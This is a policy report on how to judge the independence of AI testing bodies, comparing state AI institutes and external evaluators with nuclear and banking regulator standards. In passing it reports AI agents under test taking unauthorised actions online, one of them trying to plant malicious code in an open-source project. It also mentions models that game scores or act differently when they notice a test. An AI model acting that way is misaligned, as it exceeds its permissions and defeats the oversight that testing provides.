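# Judging the Independence of AI Testing Bodies Without an International Standard

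## What AI testing bodies are and what standard they lack

An AI testing body is an outside organisation that tests an AI company's models. These organisations include government bodies, private firms and non-profits. They focus mostly on frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, because a model with strong technical skills may also help someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. A developer that tests its own model has an interest in the result. Outside testers can correct for that, but only if they are free to choose their methods and report what they find.

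AI testing bodies have no international standard for independence comparable to those in other fields. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets requirements for the independence of nuclear regulators, and the Basel Core Principles do the same for bank supervisors.

### State institutes and external evaluators

A state AI institute is a government body that tests and studies advanced AI. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the institutes' three tasks as researching AI safety, testing models with companies before release, and issuing guidance for the public and private sectors. It adds that a single government body rarely takes on all three at once. The UK and the US announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore and the EU followed in early 2024. The UK institute is now called the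 AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the US institute is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

An external evaluator is a private or non-profit organisation that tests a developer's models, usually by agreement with the developer. A well-known example is METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own).

Anyone can pay to send questions to a released model. Testing a model before release, with its safeguards off, or with a view of its inner workings generally requires the developer's consent. This access is voluntary, meaning that the developer grants it by agreement and can withdraw it. State institutes rely on it heavily. In 2024 Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US institute, told CSIS that all the leading frontier developers had committed to working with the institute on tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*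 (2026) describes the British regime as purely voluntary. As of early 2026, Parliament had not passed the bill that would make evaluation compulsory.

External evaluators are in an even weaker position. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) observe that these evaluators can work when a developer opts in, or when it commissions and pays for the test. Either way, the developer sets the terms. Developers have reportedly withheld details of their models and demanded results on very short deadlines. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI committed to embedding outside evaluators in their companies with employee-like access, and Kalkar and colleagues already see disputes over what those evaluators may publish. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sensibly recommends that the two sides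 settle access, information handling, independence and legal protection in their agreement before the work begins.

Independent audits are becoming mandatory in some places. An Illinois law of July 2026 requires large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits by independent third parties from 2028. For now, Kalkar and colleagues write, independent evaluation "relies on the goodwill" of a small group of companies.

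### What goodwill does to a tester

Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, uses UK AISI as a warning for the institute that Germany decided in June 2026 to create. UK AISI can find a dangerous capability in a model, but it cannot necessarily make the company strengthen its safeguards or delay the release. It also needs access to the company's next model, which it may not get if it criticises the company too forcefully. The company can mention the government's test in its own model report without disclosing what the testers found or whether they thought the company's response was adequate.

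Wählisch describes an incentive but names no case in which a company cut off a tester over criticism. The incentive still does damage, because a reader of a mild report from such an institute cannot tell whether the model was safe or the testers were careful not to offend.

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) argues that institutes that leave regulation to other agencies can collaborate better with industry and so advance the science of testing. It also warns of regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees, and of voluntary relations weakening the appetite for real regulation. A standard that simply demanded distance from companies would deprive testers of the access they need, so it has to address who chooses the tests, who can end the access, and who decides what gets published.

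### Independence from companies, governments and funders

State institutes face pressure from their governments as well as from the companies they test. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US institute and gave national security, innovation and American competitiveness more weight in its mission. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in UK AISI's mandate in 15 months. Wählisch thinks a publicly funded body cannot and should not escape politics altogether, because deciding which risks are acceptable is political. But he says its findings should not depend on whether they suit the ministry in charge, and to protect them he proposes stable funding, open research priorities and freedom to publish inconvenient results.

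The government usually funds a state institute, but an external evaluator has a different funder, which may well be the company under test. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, would therefore rule out evaluators that are owned or governed by frontier companies, do other significant business with those companies, or accept payment that depends on their findings.

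*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines independent evaluation as work in which evaluators exercise their own judgement and communicate findings without undue influence from the developer or the infrastructure supplier. Infrastructure here means computing power, access to models, test data and software, as well as funding. The evaluator must also be able to run and repeat the tests and to keep working over time. An evaluator that relies on borrowed computers but publishes freely may still be unable to repeat its tests or continue its work.

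The paper's main example is Kenya's part in a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several state institutes. Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, translated test data into Kiswahili and contributed to the cybersecurity analysis. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. This does not settle whether Kenya could have repeated the test alone.

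Their scoring of philanthropic grants is open to argument. They count a grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the donor cannot withdraw it at will during the funded period, but they count credits from a technology provider as only partly controlled. That is fair while the grant lasts, but a donor with strong views about AI has a good deal of influence at renewal, and a criterion on funding should cover that too.

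A testing body can be well protected from one source of pressure and exposed to another. CSIS pointed out in 2024 that state institutes are free of the financial self-interest that raises doubts about private safety efforts, but a few months later a new administration redirected the US institute. A single verdict of "independent" would hide this difference, so a drafter needs separate criteria for independence from companies, governments and funders.

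### Formal and actual independence

A body's formal independence is what laws and contracts guarantee it, while its actual independence is how freely it behaves. Political scientists developed this distinction for regulators, and the idea of formal independence goes back to studies of central banks. Gilardi and Maggetti, in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, treat an agency's autonomy as something that statutes shape but do not fully determine.

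Formal independence is easier to check than actual independence, since anyone with the statute or contract can read the terms. Actual independence needs indirect evidence. In *Shall the law set them free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2012) collected data on the appointment of chief executives at regulatory agencies in Western Europe and used it to build a proxy for the agencies' actual independence from politics.

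AI testing bodies need their own proxies for independence. A contract clause that lets an evaluator publish is evidence of formal independence. An unfavourable report that the evaluator published, followed by access to the company's next model, is evidence of actual independence. Choosing these proxies takes care. In July 2026, AI agents that UK AISI was testing took unauthorised actions on the live internet, and one tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. The institute's staff caught and disclosed this, which is good evidence that it is candid about itself but much weaker evidence of how it would treat an embarrassing failure by a company whose cooperation it needs.

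### A benchmark and a review

An independence benchmark is a written, agreed set of criteria for judging a body's independence. (AI researchers also use "benchmark" to mean a set of test questions.) In a review, assessors apply the criteria to a particular body. Nuclear regulators usually undergo peer review, in which the assessors are officials from comparable bodies abroad. Bank supervisors undergo graded assessment, in which assessors mark each criterion on a fixed scale.

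Even an excellent set of criteria for independence could have nobody with the standing to apply it. Britain has the opposite problem, because parliamentary scrutiny has raised questions about UK AISI's mandate and independence without agreed criteria for settling them. The critics and the institute can therefore each be right by their own definition.

### The Network of state institutes

The natural place to look for agreed criteria is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which brings the state institutes together. Governments announced it at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and it held its founding meeting in San Francisco that November. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Its *Mission Statement* (2024) describes the members as technical organisations, and their work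 together has been technical. At the founding meeting, according to the US standards agency NIST, they presented the results of a first joint test and announced more than $11 million for research on synthetic content. They ran a second joint test in February 2025 and then a third, on AI agents.

On 9 December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego, the group became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presented the change as a new focus on the science of measurement and announced that Britain would coordinate the Network.

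The Network has limited power to bind anyone. When it was founded, Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024), in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, stressed that it did not set standards and had no formal procedures for admitting members or making decisions. They thought it was better to see it as a gathering than as an entity. They also noted that critics sometimes found the institutes too close to AI companies. Still, a text agreed on by testers from ten governments would carry weight, and in 2026 they began to produce one.

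In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* gave a preview, listing eight points on which members agreed and five they had yet to resolve. The agreed points include clear objectives, reproducible methods, quality checks and testing across languages, and the unresolved ones include how much information to share. Neither list includes evaluators' independence.

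### The best practice document of July 2026

The Network finished its first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in time for a July 2026 meeting in Seoul. The document is meant for "third-party evaluators", so it is the most likely place for a rule on independence.

The guidance covers only automated tests of what a model can do, in which software, often another language model, grades the answers. Under the guidance, evaluators should first decide the purpose of the test and define exactly what they want to measure. They should then choose existing test sets that fit, avoiding any that are so easy that every strong model scores near the top, or whose questions may have leaked into training data.

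Much of the document concerns elicitation, which means drawing out a model's real abilities by adjusting prompts and settings. Evaluators who tune prompts on the same questions that produce the final score will overstate the model's ability. The Network therefore recommends splitting the questions into three sets: a handful for exploration, typically 70–80% for tuning, and 20–30% held back for the reported result. Evaluators should also record every setting they tried and keep full logs of inputs and outputs, with the model and code versions, so that others can check the work.

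The advice on debugging covers models that exploit loopholes to score well without solving the task, models that behave differently when they notice a test, and models that a provider serves in a degraded form. To catch degraded models, evaluators should check that early results roughly match the developer's reported scores or other published evaluations, and investigate large gaps. This is sound engineering, but it means the outside test is checked partly against the developer's own numbers.

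The paper explicitly excludes building new tests and interpreting results. It also does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, assessments that need expert judges, tests of how a model tends to behave, studies of how much a model helps a human user, or the newer "open-world" evaluations.

The paper's 20 pages contain no rule on evaluators' independence or conflicts of interest. The word "independently" occurs once, in a glossary entry on how AI agents choose their steps. Independence is not among the stated exclusions, which all concern kinds of test or stages of testing. Two passages come near the subject. The glossary defines preregistration as agreeing on the experiments before seeing any results. This would make it harder to bend a test towards a welcome answer, and the paper calls it best practice but leaves it out of the steps for evaluators. The other passage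 suggests that evaluators working for private firms consider the firm's business objectives. This is reasonable advice when a company is choosing software to screen job applicants, but it would be dangerous when a company wants a favourable report on its own model, and the paper does not distinguish the two cases.

One member, the Canadian institute, has gone further on its own. Its post *What information should AI evaluators share?*, part of a series by Network members on the website of Canada's innovation ministry (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose potential conflicts of interest and their relationship with the developer. This is the closest that the Network or its members have come to an independence criterion, but it would require only disclosure, so an evaluator wholly owned by a developer could comply by disclosing that ownership. The post also counts the Network's own members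 among "impartial third-party entities" without offering a test of impartiality.

The next guidance will probably not fill the gap, because UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) names AI agents as the priority for further work. Web and news searches on 6 December 2026 found no later guidance from the Network on any subject.

### Independence as an undefined requirement

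Governments have begun to require independence without defining it. A California law of September 2026 will let organisations become officially designated verifiers of AI systems if they demonstrate "expertise, independence, and documented methods". Kalkar and colleagues find that many recent American bills acknowledge the lack of standards for assessing verifiers. Evaluators have written some rules of their own, but no group of governments has adopted them as a common benchmark. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes one of these, AEF-1, as the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluation.

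The most recent international text is the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which nine governments and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed on 9 November. The signatories commit to safety standards backed by "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" and name the Network as a means of making methods and results more comparable, but they do not define "independent". The developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", and under those arrangements the developer mostly decides which evaluators get access.

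## Deciding whether a voluntary tester is a regulator

The nuclear and banking benchmarks were written for regulators, public bodies with legal power over the companies they watch. Most state AI institutes test models with the developer's permission. An assessor therefore has to decide whether an institute is a regulator before applying either benchmark. Most institutes would fail a regulator's standard on points that don't affect whether they report their test results honestly.

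### Five powers that make a regulator

The IAEA's main standard on the subject is *Governmental, Legal and Regulatory Framework for Safety* (GSR Part 1), last revised in 2016. Under Requirement 3, a government must set up a regulatory body through the legal system and give it the authority, competence and resources to control nuclear facilities. Under paragraph 2.13, that authority must include the power to make a licence holder or applicant provide all necessary safety information, including information from suppliers, even when it is proprietary. The regulator must also be able to inspect the premises of the designers, suppliers, manufacturers and contractors behind a facility. An equivalent power over AI would extend to a developer's cloud provider and the contractors who prepare its training data.

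Principle 1 of the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Core Principles for effective banking supervision* (2024) sets out a similar list for bank supervisors, with seven essential criteria. Legislation must define the supervisor's responsibilities, and the safety and soundness of banks must come before any other aim. The supervisor must have full access to a bank's board, management, staff and records, and be able to visit the premises and meet senior executives. It must also be able to look into parent companies and affiliates. When it judges that a bank is breaking the rules, or is likely to be acting unsafely, it must be able to order corrections, impose sanctions and revoke the licence.

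Both documents cover powers before independence, which is Requirement 4 in the IAEA's and Principle 2 in Basel's. In these regimes, independence mostly means freedom to use those powers without interference, so a body must have the powers before it can be independent in this sense.

A drafter can take five questions from the two texts. Does the body have a legal mandate, meaning a task that legislation gives it? Can it demand information that a company would rather withhold? Can it inspect, which for AI mainly means running its own tests on the model? Can it authorise or refuse a product? Can it penalise a company that disobeys?

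A body need not pass all five to count as a regulator. Basel, for example, lets a separate authority issue bank licences, so long as the supervisor can have its views on each application considered. A sensible threshold is a legal mandate, the power to demand information, and the power to either refuse or penalise. The body needs to be able to demand information because it would otherwise have to decide based on whatever the company chooses to show it. It needs the power to refuse or penalise so that its decisions have an effect.

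Only powers that the body itself holds and can use without the developer's consent should count. Otherwise an institute could qualify as a regulator because of an agreement that the developer is free to cancel.

### Six bodies under the test

Judged on their founding documents and on the law as it stood in late 2026, six bodies come out as follows.

| Body | Legal mandate | Demand information | Inspect or test | Authorise or refuse | Penalise | Regulator? |
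|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | No | By agreement | No | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | None as of June 2026, when a bill was in committee | No | By agreement | No | No | No |
| EU AI Office | Yes, the AI Act | Yes, Article 91 | Yes, Article 92 | No licensing, but the Commission can restrict or recall a model, Article 93 | Yes, through Commission fines | Yes |
| Japan's institute | None | No | By agreement | No | No | No |
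| South Korea's institute | Yes, for research and evaluation | No, the ministry can | By agreement | No | No, the ministry can | No |
| Singapore's institute | None | No | By agreement | No | No | No |

UK AISI has described itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which the government has since abolished. No statute created the institute, so ministers can redirect or close it without a vote in Parliament. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, states that "AISI is not a regulator". It lists ten gaps in the British framework, including the lack of statutory powers over access to models and of any power to halt deployment.

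Ministers have had chances to fill those gaps. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether the institute would gain binding regulatory functions. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that on 6 December 2026 the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of advanced models.

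CAISI, part of the US Commerce Department, has changed its name again and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (Associated Press in PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). In June 2026 the House Science Committee advanced a bill to put the office into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026), so at that point it had no statute of its own. Developers have no legal duty to cooperate with it. Under an executive order, the government asks them to share previews of powerful models with it before release (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

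Japan's institute works inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body for IT skills and security. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 calls on businesses to cooperate with government policy and allows the government to study harms and issue guidance. The act sets no penalties and does not give the institute power to enforce it. In Singapore, the government made the Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University its AI safety institute in 2024. Singapore has no general AI statute for the centre to enforce.

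South Korea is harder to classify. Article 12 of its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the institute a legal mandate for research, evaluation methods and international cooperation. The Act gives its coercive powers to the Ministry of Science and ICT, which can order companies to submit material, send officials to their premises when it suspects a breach, order corrections and impose fines of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000). So the ministry, not the institute, is the regulator. Still, if the ministry ever acts against a developer over a dangerous model, it could well use the institute's tests as evidence, which would give the developer a strong reason to pressure the testers.

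### The AI Office as the contrasting case

The EU AI Office qualifies as a regulator because of three articles of the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. They apply to providers of general-purpose AI models, which include the models frontier developers sell. Article 91 lets the European Commission require a provider to hand over documents and information. Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, though it must first consult a board of member states. The Commission can ask for access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

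Under Article 93, the Commission can then tell a provider to comply with its obligations, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has uncovered, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses information, access or a required measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, so it has had only a few months to use them.

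Even so, the AI Office lacks some of the powers a nuclear regulator has. A developer does not need a licence to launch a model in Europe, and Articles 91 to 93 do not give the Office the power to enter premises. Article 75 does give it the powers of a market surveillance authority, including on-site inspection, over products that a developer builds on its own model.

The Office is also part of the Commission, which set it up in January 2024 inside one of its own departments. The power to fine belongs to the Commission, whose members are politicians. Passing the regulator test brings the Office under the stricter benchmark, where its lack of separation from the Commission would probably lower its score.

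### The case for leaving voluntary testers out

The simplest argument against applying regulator standards to the other five is that they make no decisions that need protection from outside pressure. A nuclear regulator needs that protection because it can shut a plant that both the owner and the energy ministry may want kept open. UK AISI has no comparable power, as the commentator oliritchie points out in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*.

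If an assessor graded UK AISI against Basel Principle 1, which was written for bank supervisors, the institute would fail on legislation, access, sanctions and affiliated companies. The grade would accurately reflect British law, but it would not help anyone decide whether to trust a test report, because an institute whose staff let developers edit their findings would get the same grade.

Standards written for regulators are also a poor fit for an advisory institute's relations with ministers. The Basel standard calls for a supervisor to have full discretion over its actions towards banks, because political meddling in a particular bank's case is dangerous. An advisory institute, however, needs to hear from ministers which risks worry them. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee holds that decisions about acceptable risk must ultimately rest with the government, which is accountable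 to Parliament. Asking the institute to look harder at cyberattacks is part of a minister's job, but asking it to soften a finding is not, and a standard for advisers has to distinguish between these requests.

This argument is right about powers, but it does not follow that a body without powers needs no independence. The nuclear regime also includes bodies that test and advise without deciding. GSR Part 1 allows a regulator to take outside technical advice, provided that the regulator keeps responsibility for the decision and the advisers have no conflict of interest. A state AI institute resembles those advisers much more than it resembles the regulator, but most countries have no regulator for it to advise. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, complained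 of this in July 2026 and found UK AISI technically excellent but disconnected from regulatory action.

### The case for treating them as regulators

The opposing argument is that a tester in practice does a regulator's work if a company holds back a model, or a government buys one, because of a test. Whether this happens varies widely between countries and uses.

Release decisions are the strongest example, and the United States has gone furthest. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, told Anthropic that it needed a licence to offer its two strongest models to foreigners, wherever they were. Anthropic could not separate foreign from domestic users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 1 July, according to a University of Surrey press release. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access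 to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the administration had begun to decide which companies and agencies could use the newest models. A White House official told CNBC that the White House does not approve releases by private companies.

An official denial of that kind does not settle what CAISI's results are for. The Associated Press found in November that the White House had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. According to the same story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), the centre also has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The administration finalised the testing framework in August but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared.

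These facts don't prove that a CAISI test has ever decided a release, but they do mean that outsiders couldn't tell if one had. If CAISI's findings do feed an informal licensing system, its testers face the same pressures as a regulator without the same protections, because no statute fixes their role and no decision comes with published reasons that a company or a court could examine.

The British evidence for the argument is thinner. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. That is real influence, but it works by persuasion. Developers decide whether to release a model, so the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, could only urge them in October, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system" (Cabinet Office, *Britain steps up national defences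 against growing AI risks*, 2026).

Procurement could change that. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help set the requirements that private testing firms must meet for sensitive government work, with the national accreditation service certifying the firms. A firm could then lose public contracts because of criteria the institute helped set. This is still a proposal, and they concede that it would need a deliberate political decision to widen the institute's mandate.

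Influence on public trust is the weakest of the three grounds for calling a tester a regulator, because almost anything can affect trust. Consumer magazines and university laboratories do, and nobody calls them regulators. Credit rating agencies are a closer comparison, because investors and even banking rules relied heavily on their grades. After the 2008 financial crisis, legislators in Europe and the United States tightened the rules on the agencies' conflicts of interest. They wrote these rules for bodies whose opinions other people act on, and did not turn the agencies into regulators or hold them to Basel's standards for supervisors.

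That precedent suggests a way to use both arguments. Legal powers should determine which benchmark applies, and only the AI Office has the powers to be judged as a regulator. For the other bodies, the assessor should ask who acts on their findings and how directly. An institute that publishes research on test methods needs little more than ordinary scientific integrity, but one whose results could keep a model off the market needs firm protection for those results, whatever its founding document calls it. The answer can change quickly, so the assessor should ask again whenever a government passes a new AI law or starts using the results differently.

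The same approach works for external evaluators. A private firm fails the regulator test almost by definition. California's new scheme may give some firms official status as verifiers, but that would only increase reliance on their findings and therefore the protection they need.

### Which demands survive

Some requirements for independence don't apply to a body without regulatory powers. A voluntary tester doesn't grant licences, set binding rules or impose fines, so it can't be judged on whether it is free to do these things or whether anyone can overturn its enforcement decisions.

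The demands that protect a regulator's findings apply almost unchanged to a voluntary tester. The tester should choose its own methods and reach its own conclusions, and its staff should have no financial interest in the companies they test. Its head should not be removable for an unwelcome result. Basel Principle 2 has usable wording for this rule, allowing removal only for reasons specified in law and requiring the authority to disclose them. An institute not created by statute would need a substitute for "specified in law", such as published terms of appointment. Funding and the right to publish matter at least as much as they do for a regulator, because a tester with no powers has little influence beyond its reports.

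Legal protection also matters for AI testers, for a slightly different reason. The Basel principles call for protecting supervisors against lawsuits over actions they take in good faith, since a bank may sue over a sanction. An AI tester imposes no sanctions, but a company could still sue it over a damaging report or for disclosing what the company considers a trade secret. A small non-profit would be more vulnerable to that threat than a government institute.

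### Protection against loss of access

The criterion on losing access to the companies under review is new. The older benchmarks have none because the legal power in paragraph 2.13 or Principle 1 already deals with the problem. A bank would break the law by shutting out its examiners, whereas a frontier developer can legally stop sharing models with UK AISI.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. The White House had asked both companies to keep the models from UK AISI until American agencies had tested them, according to a Politico report summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official defended it by saying "they're American companies" and said the policy applied to every new frontier model.

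Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that the interruption lasted 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) reported on 12 October that the administration had dropped the request, and the same day the British government announced that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models. By then the September models had been on sale for almost three weeks, so it was too late to test them before release.

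Wählisch worried that a company might punish a critical tester by withholding its next model. In this case the pressure came from a foreign government, and there is no sign that anything UK AISI had written provoked it. A criterion that covered only the developer's conduct would have missed this pressure. It would also miss pressure from the tester's own government, which might give up access in a trade negotiation or order an institute to leave a favoured company alone.

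The June licensing rule is a harder problem than the September request because a company cannot turn down an export control. Anthropic and OpenAI could have turned down the request, and a contract or a British statute would have given them a reason to do so. Even the AI Office, with its power to fine, could hardly make a company send it a model that American law forbade the company to export. When developers are abroad, regulators and voluntary testers can therefore both lose access because of a foreign government's decision.

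The remedies depend on who might cut off the tester's access. If a developer might, a written agreement can last beyond a single model release, list the grounds on which the company may end it, and exclude the content of the tester's findings from those grounds. If a foreign government might, the tester needs its own government's help. The Surrey researchers recommend that countries negotiate access guarantees with one another instead of relying on commercial contracts. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026) reports that Oxford researchers similarly warned MPs in July not to count on continued access to the most advanced systems.

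No agreement can guarantee access, so testers also have to rely on publicity. If a tester announces each time a developer refuses or withdraws access, and gives the reason when it knows it, readers can at least see which models went untested. Otherwise, they may assume that a skipped model passed.

A statutory right of access would be the obvious solution, and Blaise Metreweli, the head of Britain's Secret Intelligence Service, wants something close to it. On 5 December she proposed that independent evaluation before release become an established requirement, as safety assessment is in aviation and pharmaceuticals. Reynolds replied the next day that British legislation could leave the country without the technology it needs, because American and Chinese companies build the leading models.

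Reynolds wants to protect the country's ability to buy and use advanced AI, not an institute's ability to test it, but a company could withdraw both at once. The EU will help test his argument, since the same American developers now face Articles 91 to 93 there. If they keep releasing their best models in Europe, his argument gets weaker. It would still have some force, because the EU is a much bigger market than Britain and a company would lose more by leaving it.

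## How nuclear reviews test a regulator's independence

The IAEA publishes a written standard for nuclear regulators, and officials from foreign regulators visit a country, at its invitation, to compare its arrangements with that standard. Both the standard and the reviews were in use in 2007, when reviewers judged Japan's nuclear regulator to be independent. After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant, a parliamentary inquiry concluded that the same regulator had fallen under the influence of the plant's owner. Anyone drafting a standard for AI testing bodies needs to know whether the 2007 misjudgment was due to the standard or the reviewers.

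### What a government must guarantee

Under Requirement 4 of the current standard, the IAEA's GSR Part 1, a government must ensure that its regulator is effectively independent in making safety decisions and functionally separate from any body whose duties or interests could unduly influence them. Paragraph 2.7 acknowledges that no regulator is entirely separate from the rest of government, but requires that it be able to decide and act without undue pressure or constraint. A regulator can therefore be part of a ministry and still meet the standard if the ministry does not interfere in its safety decisions.

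Paragraph 2.8 lists the conditions for independence. A regulator must have enough authority, competent staff and money to do its work on time. It must be able to make its own decisions at every stage of a facility's life, including during an accident. It must be free from political and economic pressure, and from pressure by government departments or the companies it regulates. It must be able to give independent advice to other parts of government, including at the highest levels, and to deal directly with foreign regulators. Access to the highest levels matters most when the regulator needs to challenge its own minister. If it can reach the head of government only through the energy minister, it can't easily warn that energy policy is making a plant unsafe.

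Paragraphs 2.9 to 2.11 deal with conflicts of interest. Under 2.9, a government must not give the regulator duties that conflict with safety, such as promoting nuclear power. Under 2.10, staff may have no direct or indirect interest in the facilities or companies beyond what regulating them requires. Under 2.11, the regulator must be separate from any government department that runs a reactor. Paragraph 2.9 would be awkward for CAISI, because the Trump administration gave American competitiveness more weight in the center's mission.

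### What the regulator owes

Requirement 17, detailed in paragraphs 4.6 to 4.10, prohibits the regulator from acting in ways that compromise its independence. The regulator must prevent or resolve conflicts of interest, and its staff must put safety ahead of their personal views. It must take special care when recruiting from the companies it regulates and stress independence when training those recruits. When it consults the companies or promoters of the technology, it must stay clearly separate from them. When a facility poses a significant radiation risk, it must intervene regardless of the cost to the company.

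Separating the two sets of duties shows who has to fix a problem. A minister can damage a tester's independence by cutting its budget, and the tester can damage it by letting an evaluator work on a former employer's model. A single mark against the tester would put no pressure on the minister.

### Guidance on evidence

The standard relies heavily on words such as "sufficient" and "undue" but sets no thresholds for them. The IAEA's 2018 guide, *Organization, Management and Staffing of the Regulatory Body for Safety* (GSG-12), gives an assessor more concrete things to look for.

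The most concrete advice is about funding. The law should define how the regulator is funded, and departments that promote nuclear power should have no say over its budget. Fees from companies are acceptable, but the regulator should not depend on fines, which would give it a financial reason to find violations. The government may set the total budget, while the regulator decides how to divide it among its tasks. An assessor can check all of this by reading the statute and the regulator's accounts.

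On political independence, the guide recommends procedures for recording and publishing decisions with their legal and technical justification. Outsiders can then see when a decision departs from the technical case for it. The regulator should still be accountable, for example through a direct reporting line to the highest levels of government, or through regular audits and peer reviews with published results.

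The guide also treats competence as part of independence. A regulator whose staff can't judge a company's analysis has to accept it, even if the law guarantees the regulator's independence. Independence doesn't require hostility towards companies, and the guide acknowledges that no regulator can be absolutely independent of government, because it works within the state's laws and budget.

### Who writes the standard and whom it binds

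IAEA staff and consultants draft each standard, and committees of national experts review it. The draft then goes to all member states for comment, after which the Commission on Safety Standards, a group of senior government officials, endorses the final version. The IAEA's Board of Governors must also approve requirements, which use "shall", but not guides, which use "should".

Many of the people who write the standard also have to meet it. A chart in the Government of Japan's *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents*, published after Fukushima, lists a deputy head of the Japanese regulator as a member of the commission. The commission's chairman, André-Claude Lacoste, headed the French regulator and had led the 2007 review of Japan. Regulators are more likely to accept rules that their colleagues negotiated, but the members have little reason to write a rule that their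 own countries would fail.

The standard binds the IAEA in its own operations and states in operations the IAEA assists. Otherwise, each country decides whether to adopt it. The binding rule for most nuclear countries is Article 8(2) of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a 1994 treaty. Each party must take appropriate steps to keep the regulator's functions effectively separate from those of any organisation that promotes or uses nuclear energy. Article 8(1) adds that the regulator must have adequate authority, competence, money and staff. Neither paragraph mentions political pressure. The parties discuss each other's national reports at regular meetings, but no outside body rules on whether they comply.

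### A review from invitation to follow-up

The IAEA reviews national regulators through Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) missions. France hosted the first full-scope mission in 2006, and the IAEA has now run more than a hundred, counting follow-up visits. *原子力規制委員会の取組* (2026), the annual report of Japan's current regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), gives an unusually full account of one mission.

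The host government requests a mission and agrees on its scope with the IAEA. Japan made its formal request in the 2023 fiscal year and settled the dates and topics at a preparatory meeting in September 2025. Hosts can keep the scope narrow, as Japan did in 2007 when it asked for a review of nuclear power plants only, without radiation protection.

The regulator then assesses itself. From January 2025, NRA divisions drafted answers to the IAEA's questions about how well Japan's arrangements matched the standard, and staff who knew the standard well checked them. Senior officials wrote an action plan to address the weak points. The NRA's commissioners debated the package in October, and the NRA sent it to the IAEA on 25 November. This is an efficient way to prepare and makes a regulator examine itself closely, but the reviewers begin with the regulator's own account.

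The team visited from 26 January to 6 February 2026. Its 18 experts, from 17 countries, and five IAEA staff members interviewed officials and watched inspections. Most IRRS experts are senior regulators in their home countries.

The findings come in three kinds. A recommendation identifies a shortfall against the requirements, a suggestion identifies something worth improving, and a good practice is something other countries might copy. The team's report lists each finding under the clause it is based on, so a reader can check whether the finding addresses the clause. Unlike bank reviews, these reviews give no overall grade. The IAEA warns readers not to compare countries by counting findings, which is sensible but leaves no simple way to tell a strong regulator from a weak one.

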